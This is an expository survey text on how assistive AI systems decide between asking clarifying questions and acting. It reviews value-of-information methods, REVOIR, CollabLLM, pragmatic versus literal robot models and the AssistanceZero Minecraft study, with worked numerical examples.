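Acting first beats asking, which scores 9, when k is below 2.5. Asking always lowers the user's score by 1, while a correction lowers it by k only if the guess was wrong. The assistant should therefore act first when the probability of a wrong guess times the loss from correcting it is less than the loss from asking. The non-refundable ticket fits the same rule with k = 20, because a wrong guess leaves the user at −10 instead of 10. Booking at once then scores 2, and the probability of a correct guess must still exceed 0.95 for it to beat asking.

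All this assumes that the user notices the mistake. Suppose k is only 1, but the user spots a wrong booking in time with probability q and otherwise ends up with a useless ticket. Booking first is then worth 2 + 7.6q, which exceeds 9 only if q is above about 0.92. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the user doesn't read the confirmation email, asking is better again. A veto, which lets the user object before anything has happened, also gives the assistant information, as *When a planning assistant leaves the decision to people* explains.

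### Information that changes no decision

Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. This is easier to compute because it needs only the belief and a model of the answers, but it can lead the assistant to ask the wrong question. Asking which Portland the user means removes 0.97 bits. Suppose the assistant also thinks the user is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and this airline assigns seats at random. Asking about seats removes a full bit, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask about seats first. The value of that information is zero, because the answer wouldn't change what the assistant books.

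An answer about the right subject can still be worthless if it is unreliable. Suppose the user replies by voice and the speech recogniser gets the city right 90% of the time. Following the reply is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the value of the information falls from 8 to 6. If the recogniser is right only 60% of the time, following the reply is worth 2, the same as booking Oregon without asking. The reply still shifts the assistant's belief in Oregon, to 0.69 or 0.5, but in neither case can the assistant do better than booking Oregon.

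Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, found the same flaw in how robots learn reward functions. A robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair it expects to give the most information about the reward function's parameters. But many different parameters lead to the same behaviour, so the robot wastes questions on telling them apart. For each possible answer, Ellis and colleagues instead sample pairs of reward functions from the belief the robot would then hold, and measure how closely they agree in practice, for example in how they rank a set of movements. The robot asks the question that should bring the most agreement. In tests with simulated answers, this method was up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred to new settings.

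Information gain is a special case of both methods, in which the assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth, so its whole task is to be certain. That may be a sensible goal when nobody knows yet what the information will be used for, but an assistant booking a ticket has a more specific goal.

### Planners that assume the answer will arrive anyway

The shortcut that Javdani and colleagues used for their robot arm, averaging over goals as if all uncertainty would vanish after the next step, is known as QMDP. It gives each action the score

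Σ_θ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ),

where Q is the best long-run result of taking action a when the goal is known to be θ. In the Portland example, booking Oregon scores 2. Asking scores −1 + 10 = 9, because the planner assumes it will know the city on the next step. But waiting a step for free scores 10 for the same reason. The planner waits, learns nothing, repeats the calculation and waits again.

A planner of this kind therefore never accepts a penalty for asking if it can wait without one. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as "merely incidental". If waiting also carries a penalty, the planner may still ask, but only because asking is the least penalized way to pass the time. It would choose an irrelevant question instead if that question had a lower penalty, such as 0.9.

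Arora and colleagues make a stronger claim, which doesn't quite hold. They use a well-known puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. In their version, the reward is 100 for opening the other door, 0 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which reveals where the tiger is. They say that such planners never listen. But by the formula above, listening scores −1 + 100 = 99 and opening a door scores 50, so the planner would listen, because it has no way to wait without a penalty. Their other example supports their claim better. A drone searches a grid of nine cells for a car, with a reward of −1 for flying to the next cell and −2 for climbing to see the whole grid. A planner that assumes it will know the car's position after one step gains nothing by climbing, so it flies in some direction instead.

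The assumption does little harm when people reveal their goals without being asked, as they do when steering a robot arm. In other cases, full planning over beliefs corrects the error in principle, but approximate search can reintroduce it. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that look promising so far. Actions that gather information delay the reward, and their benefit appears only in simulations that later use the information well. With limited computing time, the planner often simulates these actions too few times for their value to become clear.

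*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses value of information to decide when a robot should interrupt a person. At each step, the system considers pairs of actions it could ask the person to choose between, and asks about the best pair if its estimated value exceeds a threshold. Myers and colleagues point out that the estimate is too optimistic in scoring the future as though the robot will know the task, as QMDP does, and too pessimistic in assuming the robot will never ask again. They argue that these errors may partly cancel out, since the robot will probably ask in the situations where it most needs to know the task. In a driving simulation, their method scored higher than asking at random or asking whenever uncertainty was high, and needed fewer questions.

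### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

These calculations need a list of goals, a probability for each and a model of how people reply. A language assistant has none of these to begin with. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model supply all of them while the assistant is running, with no extra training. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows on each turn:

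1. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the user means, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to sum to one, serve as the belief.
2. The model drafts a reply or plan and rates it against each hypothesis. The average rating, weighted by the belief and less any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
3. The model drafts several questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the answer that a user with that intent would give, updates the belief, drafts a new reply and rates it. The average, less the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
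4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, the assistant asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

If the user can correct the assistant afterwards, the value of acting also depends on how likely a correction is and how much a second attempt is worth. On the question-answering task below, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at one minus the weight of the most likely hypothesis, which would be 0.4 for Portland.

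The proof about free information assumes that the assistant finds the best action after each answer, but a language model may not. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose each of K drafts comes within ε of the best possible result with probability at least 1 − δ, and all results lie within a range of D. All K drafts miss with probability at most δᴷ, so the expected shortfall is at most ε + (D − ε)δᴷ. With D = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 4.8 for one draft and about 1.2 for three. A question worth 8 would still be worth asking in either case, but a question worth 3 might not be if the model writes only one draft.

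#### Ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. For example, a question about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* could refer to the 1947 film or a remake. One language model played a user who had one meaning in mind, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. REVOIR applied no penalty for messages up to a word budget and a rising penalty beyond it.

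Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it was shown the correct answer and only had to phrase it. With REVOIR, it scored 0.537 when it asked about two questions per conversation, and 0.553 when it had a larger word budget and asked between five and six, so the first two questions brought most of the benefit. A version of REVOIR that maximised information gain never scored above 0.540, and it asked nine questions at its largest budget. The gap between the two versions is small, probably because different meanings of the users' questions usually need different answers, so most of what the assistant can learn is useful.

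In a second version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer. At the largest word budget, REVOIR went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, as the calculation with k predicts. At the smallest budget, it asked half as many questions as before, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The most common alternative was ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out a thought before each action. It asked more questions when corrections were available than when they were not.

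More reasoning did not lead to better decisions about when to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it rarely asked for clarification, and its scores improved little and unevenly. They conclude that the model uses the extra reasoning to work on its answer rather than to check whether it has understood the question. They found similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are small models in their families, so larger ones may behave differently.

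When Gemini reasoned first and then answered without asking a question, it often listed an answer for every meaning it could identify. This outscored all the methods that asked questions, partly because the grading didn't penalise length. Covering every case is an alternative to asking when the output is text and there are few cases. For example, an assistant could list fares to both Portlands, but it wouldn't make sense for it to buy both tickets.

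#### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to the kitchen example. An assistant in a text simulation with more than 230 objects has to prepare a meal, such as an omelette for breakfast, for a simulated user with preferences it can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. These are the results for users the system had not met before:

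| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, belief over whole sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate belief for each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with example profiles of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
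| Told the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples reached 58.8% for previously seen users, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned model. The 56.0% is a better guide than the 58.8%, because the examples used for the latter included the tested user's own profile. In both cases, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model.

The table also shows that REVOIR's performance depends heavily on how it represents its belief about preferences. Without examples, it did no better than ordinary prompting when each hypothesis was a complete set of preferences. It improved by 16 points when it tracked the probability of each preference separately, even though the rule for comparing asking and acting stayed the same. REVOIR outperformed the assistant that always asks only when it had the example profiles, so that lead probably comes more from better guesses about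 what people tend to like than from better questions.

#### One question ahead, and simulated people

REVOIR assumes that it will act straight after the next answer, so it can miss questions that are valuable only together. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either Portland and either of two days. The right ticket is worth 10, a ticket with the wrong city or day is worth −10, and each question subtracts 1. After one answer, the assistant would still have only an even chance of booking the right ticket, so asking one question and then booking would be worth 0 − 1 = −1 on average. REVOIR would therefore do nothing, which is worth 0, even though asking both questions and then booking would be worth 10 − 2 = 8.

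In the cooking task, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't make the dough first and ask about the filling later, as the robot in the pie example did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that estimating the value of questions asked mid-task will need new methods.

The users were all simulated. Nine people checked some of the question-answering conversations. In 72 of 89 cases, they agreed with the simulator on whether the final answer would have satisfied the user, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users would probably accept more answers and correct fewer, which would change the value of acting first. They are also less attentive than simulated users. To test the effect of this, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user dismiss 20% of clarification requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". When the answer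 ended the conversation, REVOIR still scored highest, although its model of the user didn't account for such replies.

### Training a model to ask

REVOIR repeats its calculation on every turn, and even at its smallest word budget it used about four times as many tokens as ReAct. An alternative is to simulate the later turns during training and then use the trained model alone, which makes it a reactive assistant, like AssistanceZero with its search switched off.

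Single-turn RLHF tends to discourage clarifying questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead score each clarifying question by the answers it leads to. They use factual questions for which several annotators gave different correct answers, and treat each answer as the one a different user wants. Each simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the model answers, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The researchers score direct answers the same way, prefer them in a tie, and train the model on the resulting preferences.

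Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers it found. Direct answers scored between 21 and 25. Models that always asked one question scored between 28 and 31 when trained on ordinary single-turn preferences, and between 33 and 37 when trained on simulated outcomes. Questions helped even when the original query wasn't ambiguous, but this calls for caution because the simulated user, unlike a real person with a question, knew the answer. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but hints may have remained.

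Learning when to ask proved harder than learning what to ask. A Llama 2 model that chose between asking and answering scored 24.3, while one that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model to decide when to ask. It recognised ambiguous queries more accurately than the first model (59.0% against 53.7%), but its answers scored slightly lower, at 23.9. Some ambiguous queries aren't worth clarifying, because the model would get the answer wrong anyway. The difference in scores is small, but we would expect it if the value of information is distinct from uncertainty.

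*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer tasks. During training, a second language model plays a user with a hidden goal, and the conversation continues for a few turns after each response. The response's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations. The score combines how well the final result matches a reference, a penalty for length, and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

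In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words but didn't say how to handle details such as capital letters. One response guessed the details and gave complete code, while the other asked about them. The code scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness. Both scored zero on a reward for correctness, since the code was wrong and the question wasn't code. When the conversation was simulated two or three turns further, the question led to a correct function and scored far higher. Across the document-writing task, looking one to three turns ahead produced better results than any of the immediate rewards.

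Wu and colleagues compared their trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. The best trained versions solved 14.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the prompted model. Interactivity ratings rose by 46% on average, but training had rewarded the same kind of rating.

They also tested CollabLLM with people, asking 201 online workers to write a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Compared with the model prompted to ask questions, it cut the time by 15.6%. One person complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". These results are better evidence than any simulation that good questions can save people time, although people also complained about having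 to repeat information to CollabLLM.

CollabLLM's training in asking questions carried over imperfectly to a new task. On a question-answering test that Wu and colleagues hadn't trained it for, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the fine-tuning method from the cooking task to CondAmbigQA, the trained model scored about 0.45, below the 0.495 for answering directly. They suspect the training used the wrong measure, which was how much each question raised the probability of the reference answer. They didn't test CollabLLM or Zhang and colleagues' method, so neither can be compared directly with REVOIR.

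Training also fixes the penalty for asking a question. Under the scoring rule of Zhang and colleagues, a direct answer is preferred only in a tie, so a question that helps one user in ten beats a direct answer, however much the question annoys the other nine. To raise the penalty, a developer would have to relabel the preferences and retrain the model. REVOIR takes the penalty as an input, so a user can raise it temporarily, for example while driving.

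## When the person also adapts to the assistant

So far, the person has followed a fixed policy and the assistant has looked for the best response to it. But people may act differently when they know that someone is trying to help them. A user who suspects that the booking assistant will guess Oregon may type "Portland, Maine", although "Portland" is quicker. Behaviour is *pedagogic* when a person chooses actions partly to inform the assistant. An assistant is *pragmatic* if it assumes that people act this way, and *literal* if it assumes that they act as they would alone.

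The difference can change what the assistant does. Suppose the probabilities of 0.6 for Oregon and 0.4 for Maine come from the user's travel history, before the assistant considers the wording of the request. A literal assistant expects users to say just "Portland" for either city, so it stays at 0.6 and asks. A pragmatic assistant might expect 95% of users who want Maine to name the state. Hearing just "Portland" then raises its probability of Oregon to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.95, so it books without asking. This saves a question if users are that careful. Otherwise, the true probability is still 0.6, and booking has an expected value of 2, compared with 9 for asking.

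### Why teaching can beat demonstrating

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person can do better by teaching than by doing a task as well as possible. In their office-supplies example, the robot assumes that people make whatever is immediately worth most, so it makes 90 staples if it sees the person make two staples, and 50 of each item if it sees the person make one of each.

A person who puts a weight of θ = 0.49 on paperclips slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and lead to 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth only 1 but leads to 50 more of each, for a total of 51. The person is therefore better off giving up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. In general, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so one of each is better once θ exceeds 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, it remains the best choice up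 to 51/92, about 0.554. For someone working alone, one of each is a best choice only at exactly 0.5.

In this example, the robot's best action after each observation is the same whether it interprets the person literally or pragmatically, so all the gain comes from the person adapting to the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in a simulated navigation task. A person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after teaching, even though it interpreted everything as an ordinary demonstration. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes, because a robot that expects random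 behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection predicts the same path for many reward functions, so the person can't show which one is correct.

### Robots that expect teaching

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) let the person and the robot adapt to each other. Their simulated person favours actions with high long-run value, including the value of what the robot will learn from them. The robot uses this rule to interpret the person's actions. Each one's behaviour depends on the other's, so the method solves for both together. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and a fairly rational person, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time. This fell to 46% when the person ignored the robot's uncertainty and the robot assumed this. With a very erratic person, the figures were 29% and 24%.

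A person can signal what they want by doing nothing. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) consider a similar kitchen, where a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. In the best solution, the person prepares tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. Preparing bread would help make the sandwich, but doing so might mislead the robot because soup needs bread too.

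Malik and colleagues also made such solutions much faster to compute. The coordinator in the original reduction has to consider every rule that assigns an action to each possible goal, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. But because the person knows the goal, once the robot's plan is fixed, the best action for each goal can be found directly, without searching over whole rules. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

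These high success rates depend on the person teaching the assistant. When Malik and colleagues simulated people who didn't teach, success fell from over 90% to about 70% for rational people and about 40% for people who made mistakes.

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac show that a literal robot may leave the person no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and only the person knows which. They have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

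Their analysis builds up four models, each defined by the one before:

1. The *solitary person* ignores the robot. Someone who wants the wide shape places a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, and so chooses each half the time.
2. The *literal robot* assumes it is watching the solitary person.
3. The *teaching person* predicts how the literal robot would respond to each action, and picks the action with the best joint result.
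4. The *pragmatic robot* assumes it is watching the teaching person.

Let b be the robot's starting belief that the person wants the wide shape. The most telling thing the person can do is place a block at the side, which has probability 1 if they want the wide shape and 1/2 if they want the tall one. The literal robot's belief then becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25, the belief rises only to 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it completes that shape by placing the last block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot concludes that they want the tall shape and adds the side block. The robot therefore builds the tall shape whatever the person does. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, where the formula gives 1/2. Modeling the person as more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes they never make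 a mistake.

### How pragmatic reading removes the ceiling

If the literal robot always took its best action, someone who wanted the wide shape would score 0 either way and have no reason to prefer one block over the other. Lazarski and Fisac therefore have the teaching person expect a slightly unreliable robot, which usually but not always takes the better action. At one such setting, with b = 0.25, the literal robot would follow a side block with another side block 40% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The person's expected scores are then:

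| The person wants | Score for a side block | Score for a top block |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the top block, because that leaves the robot much less uncertain. Only people who want the wide shape should start at the side. A pragmatic robot that sees a side block therefore assigns probability 1 to the wide shape, whatever nonzero probability it started with, and completes that shape.

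The pragmatic robot can be that certain only if the person always takes the higher-scoring action, however small the difference. If the person expects the literal robot to be ten times as sensitive to differences in value, the gap between the two actions shrinks to about 0.04 for either shape. Someone who is at all careless would often miss a difference that small, and the pragmatic robot should then be less sure. In practice, people may use the top block to signal the tall shape because it seems natural, without calculating anything.

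One round of this reasoning is enough to solve the whole game if two conditions hold:

- For each goal, the teaching person's best actions are not also best for any other goal.
- Signalling is free, meaning that after the signal the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Lazarski and Fisac call such games *action-separable*. No pair of policies can do better than a pair in which the robot knows the goal. In these games, the teaching person and the pragmatic robot do as well as that pair for every goal, so their policies are optimal. The QMDP assumption that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step holds here, so the robot doesn't have to plan over future beliefs. The algorithm's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

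The conditions are hard to meet. The office-supplies game meets neither, because three actions can't identify every possible θ, and the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send the signal. The Portland request comes close to meeting them, since typing "Maine" takes only a few extra keystrokes. Games in which one action is best for several goals would need more rounds, and Lazarski and Fisac leave those games to future work.

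### What happens if people don't teach

A pragmatic robot can go wrong when people are not trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. A teaching person with a pragmatic robot
2. A teaching person with a literal robot
3. A solitary person with a literal robot
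4. A solitary person with a pragmatic robot

Each step follows from a definition. A teaching person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching person. A literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a solitary one, because teaching, by definition, doesn't lower the result with a literal robot. A solitary person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a solitary person. Reading a solitary person pragmatically is therefore at least as bad as reading a teacher literally.

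Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from real people. Sixty online workers had moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also receive the points the learner earned. These teachers tended to visit more of the safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. The robots had to work out the true reward function from each path.

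As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly.

One explanation is that not everyone in the teaching group taught as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

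Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not make it more accurate. Milli and Dragan show why this can happen, using an example with two goals and nine observed actions, three of which are ambiguous. One of the three comes from a person with the first goal and two from people with the second. Under the better-predicting model, both goals lead to the ambiguous action equally often, so the robot gives each goal a probability of 1/2. The other model overstates how often the second goal leads to it, so the robot gives that goal a probability of 2/3, which happens to match the data. The joint probability of the right answers is 1/8 under the better-predicting model and 4/27 under the other. This result depends on the robot starting with even odds, although two-thirds of the data come from the second goal. With a correct starting belief, the robot would have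 reached 2/3 under the better-predicting model as well.

### The reply from Lazarski and Fisac

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This gives people more control over the outcome and makes the robot less overconfident than a literal one. They call the robot corrigible because the person can redirect it through ordinary actions. This is a narrower sense of the word than the one discussed in *When a planning assistant leaves the decision to people*.

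To compare the two positions, suppose a quarter of people in the block example want the wide shape, as the robot believes. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 75% of the time with either kind of person. The pragmatic robot is right every time with teachers. With solitary people, it is right 62.5% of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape start with a side block and get the wide shape instead.

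These figures follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, which compares two ways of being wrong about the person, but they don't favour the literal robot overall. Pragmatic reading gains 25 percentage points with teachers and loses 12.5 with everyone else, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. In general, for b below 1/3, the required share of teachers is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which rises to 78% if only one person in ten wants the wide shape. Pragmatic reading therefore needs the most teachers when the robot has good reason for its initial confidence. If more people want the wide shape than the robot believes, the required share is lower.

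The two robots also fail different people. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic robot fails some people who want the tall shape, but they could get it next time by starting with the top block. This supports the argument about control, as long as people discover what the robot expects. They may not, and sometimes more than one convention would work. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a red and a blue button to tell a robot whether to fetch a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the obvious code, but the reverse works equally well if both sides expect it. *Where assistance fits in cooperative AI* covers learning a shared convention over repeated play.

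Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study with real people and found some signs that people teach robots, but they call this evidence "very preliminary". Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead. The office-supplies example supports their suggestion, because a literal robot in that example already gets the full benefit of a good teacher.

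### People who are still learning what they like

A person can teach an assistant only what they already know, and in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the person is still learning which options they like. In each round, the person requests an option, and the robot carries out either that option or a different one. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the request. This resembles an app that orders dinner for someone who has just moved to a new city and doesn't yet know which restaurants they like.

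If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally makes a mistake, the assistant can choose whatever they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total regret then stays finite, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose the user of a food-ordering app knows one dish well, tries a better restaurant on a bad night, and goes back to requesting the familiar dish. The app orders it every time, so the user never gets the evidence that would change their mind.

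A robot can avoid this by usually following the person's most common request, but still trying every option occasionally, less and less often over time. As long as the person most often requests the option with the best average so far, the share of poor choices falls to zero. The robot explores on the person's behalf and learns from their later requests how they judged the results.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist several kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds, each with four options and a reward of either 0 or 1. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward, depending on what the robot assumed about the learner.

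| How the person chooses | Correct assumption | Assumes the person already knows what they like | Assumes the person mostly picks the best option so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
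| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

When the robot assumed that learners already knew what they liked, four of the five did worse than with no assistance. The assumption in the last column helped all four of the weaker learners, so a robot may not need exactly the right model. But other wrong models of learning did harm. Even with the correct assumption, the near-optimal learner did slightly worse with assistance, because the training found only approximate solutions.

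A person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone, because they keep abandoning the best option whenever it has a bad round. But the robot can tell from each request whether the previous round was a win, so it can work out every reward and apply the best known strategy itself. With assistance, this learner's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across the simulated learners, the more a learner's first five requests revealed about the best option, the lower the regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

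In another version, the robot goes first in each round and either chooses an option itself or lets the person choose. The trained robot first tried the options so that the person could see the results. It then watched the person choose for a while before settling on the option the person seemed to prefer. It began by trying the options only if it had trained with people who were still learning. A myopic assistant would have no reason to run these early trials, since they help only through the person's later choices.

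The simulated people followed simple fixed rules, and the options never changed. When the robot could overrule a request, the person could make one purely to pass on information. In the version where the robot went first, it learned only from choices that took effect, so switching to report a loss used up a real turn, which made the rule of switching after every loss less attractive.

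## Experiments that compare planning and reactive assistants

When a planning assistant does better than a reactive one in an experiment, planning is only one possible reason. The planning assistant may also have learned from more recordings of people, trained with a more realistic simulated person, or used more computing power. A fair comparison therefore gives both assistants the same:

- task, including the possible goals, the available actions and the measure of success;
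- human data, such as recordings of people working alone or with a helper;
- human model in training, and the same real or simulated people in the test;
- amount of computation, both in training and for each action in use.

"Planning" covers several properties, and experiments have to test them separately. Experimenters can test search at the time of use by running one trained assistant with its search on and then off. They can test search during training by training two assistants for the same reward with the same simulated person and letting only one of them search. They can test how far ahead the assistant looks by training the same system once to optimize for immediate results and once for results over the whole task.

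The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues includes a clean test of search during use and a less evenly matched test of search during training. It doesn't test the horizon separately.

### The building task

The Minecraft world in this study is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This makes more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a small share are usually available at once. The goal is to build a house from a collection that people made in an earlier study, and the test houses don't appear in training. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

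The shared reward is the reduction in the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken, so a correct action by either player earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. Some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation the person has outlined, require little knowledge of the goal, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

AssistanceZero can't store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It predicts the goal block by block instead, which takes only 11,000 numbers. These are enough to score a single action, because the immediate reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that spot. Suppose the network gives an empty location a 0.7 probability of being stone in the finished house and a 0.3 probability of staying empty. Placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability of stone were only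 0.4, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would usually do better to wait for more evidence.

At each step of a simulated future, the search tries the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Here h is the history so far, Q(h, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a, and π is the network's policy output. N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried a, N(h) is the total over all actions, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards actions that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried.

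After sampling the person's reply, the search estimates the reward as

R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h′),

where h′ is the history with both new actions added. Because the goal prediction uses h′, the search can give credit to an action for what the person's reply would reveal.

The network learns to predict goals by training on completed games, for which the system can look up the true house. Its predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%.

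### Choosing a simulated builder

Training takes millions of steps, so the assistant has to practise with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour for this role. Two learned to build houses as efficiently as possible through reinforcement learning. Three imitated recordings of real people, and three combined imitation with search, using a method called piKL. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people. The person built alone in nine sessions, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

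The table shows both reward-maximising models and, for the other two kinds of model, the versions that used all 18 recordings. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action a person took, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Finished after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
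| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the piKL model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 1 in 7, compared with about 1 in 940 for the AlphaZero model. The pure imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated over a long session. piKL searches for rewarding actions and uses the imitation model to stay close to what people do. One setting controls the balance, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value at which the simulated builder worked at about the speed of real people.

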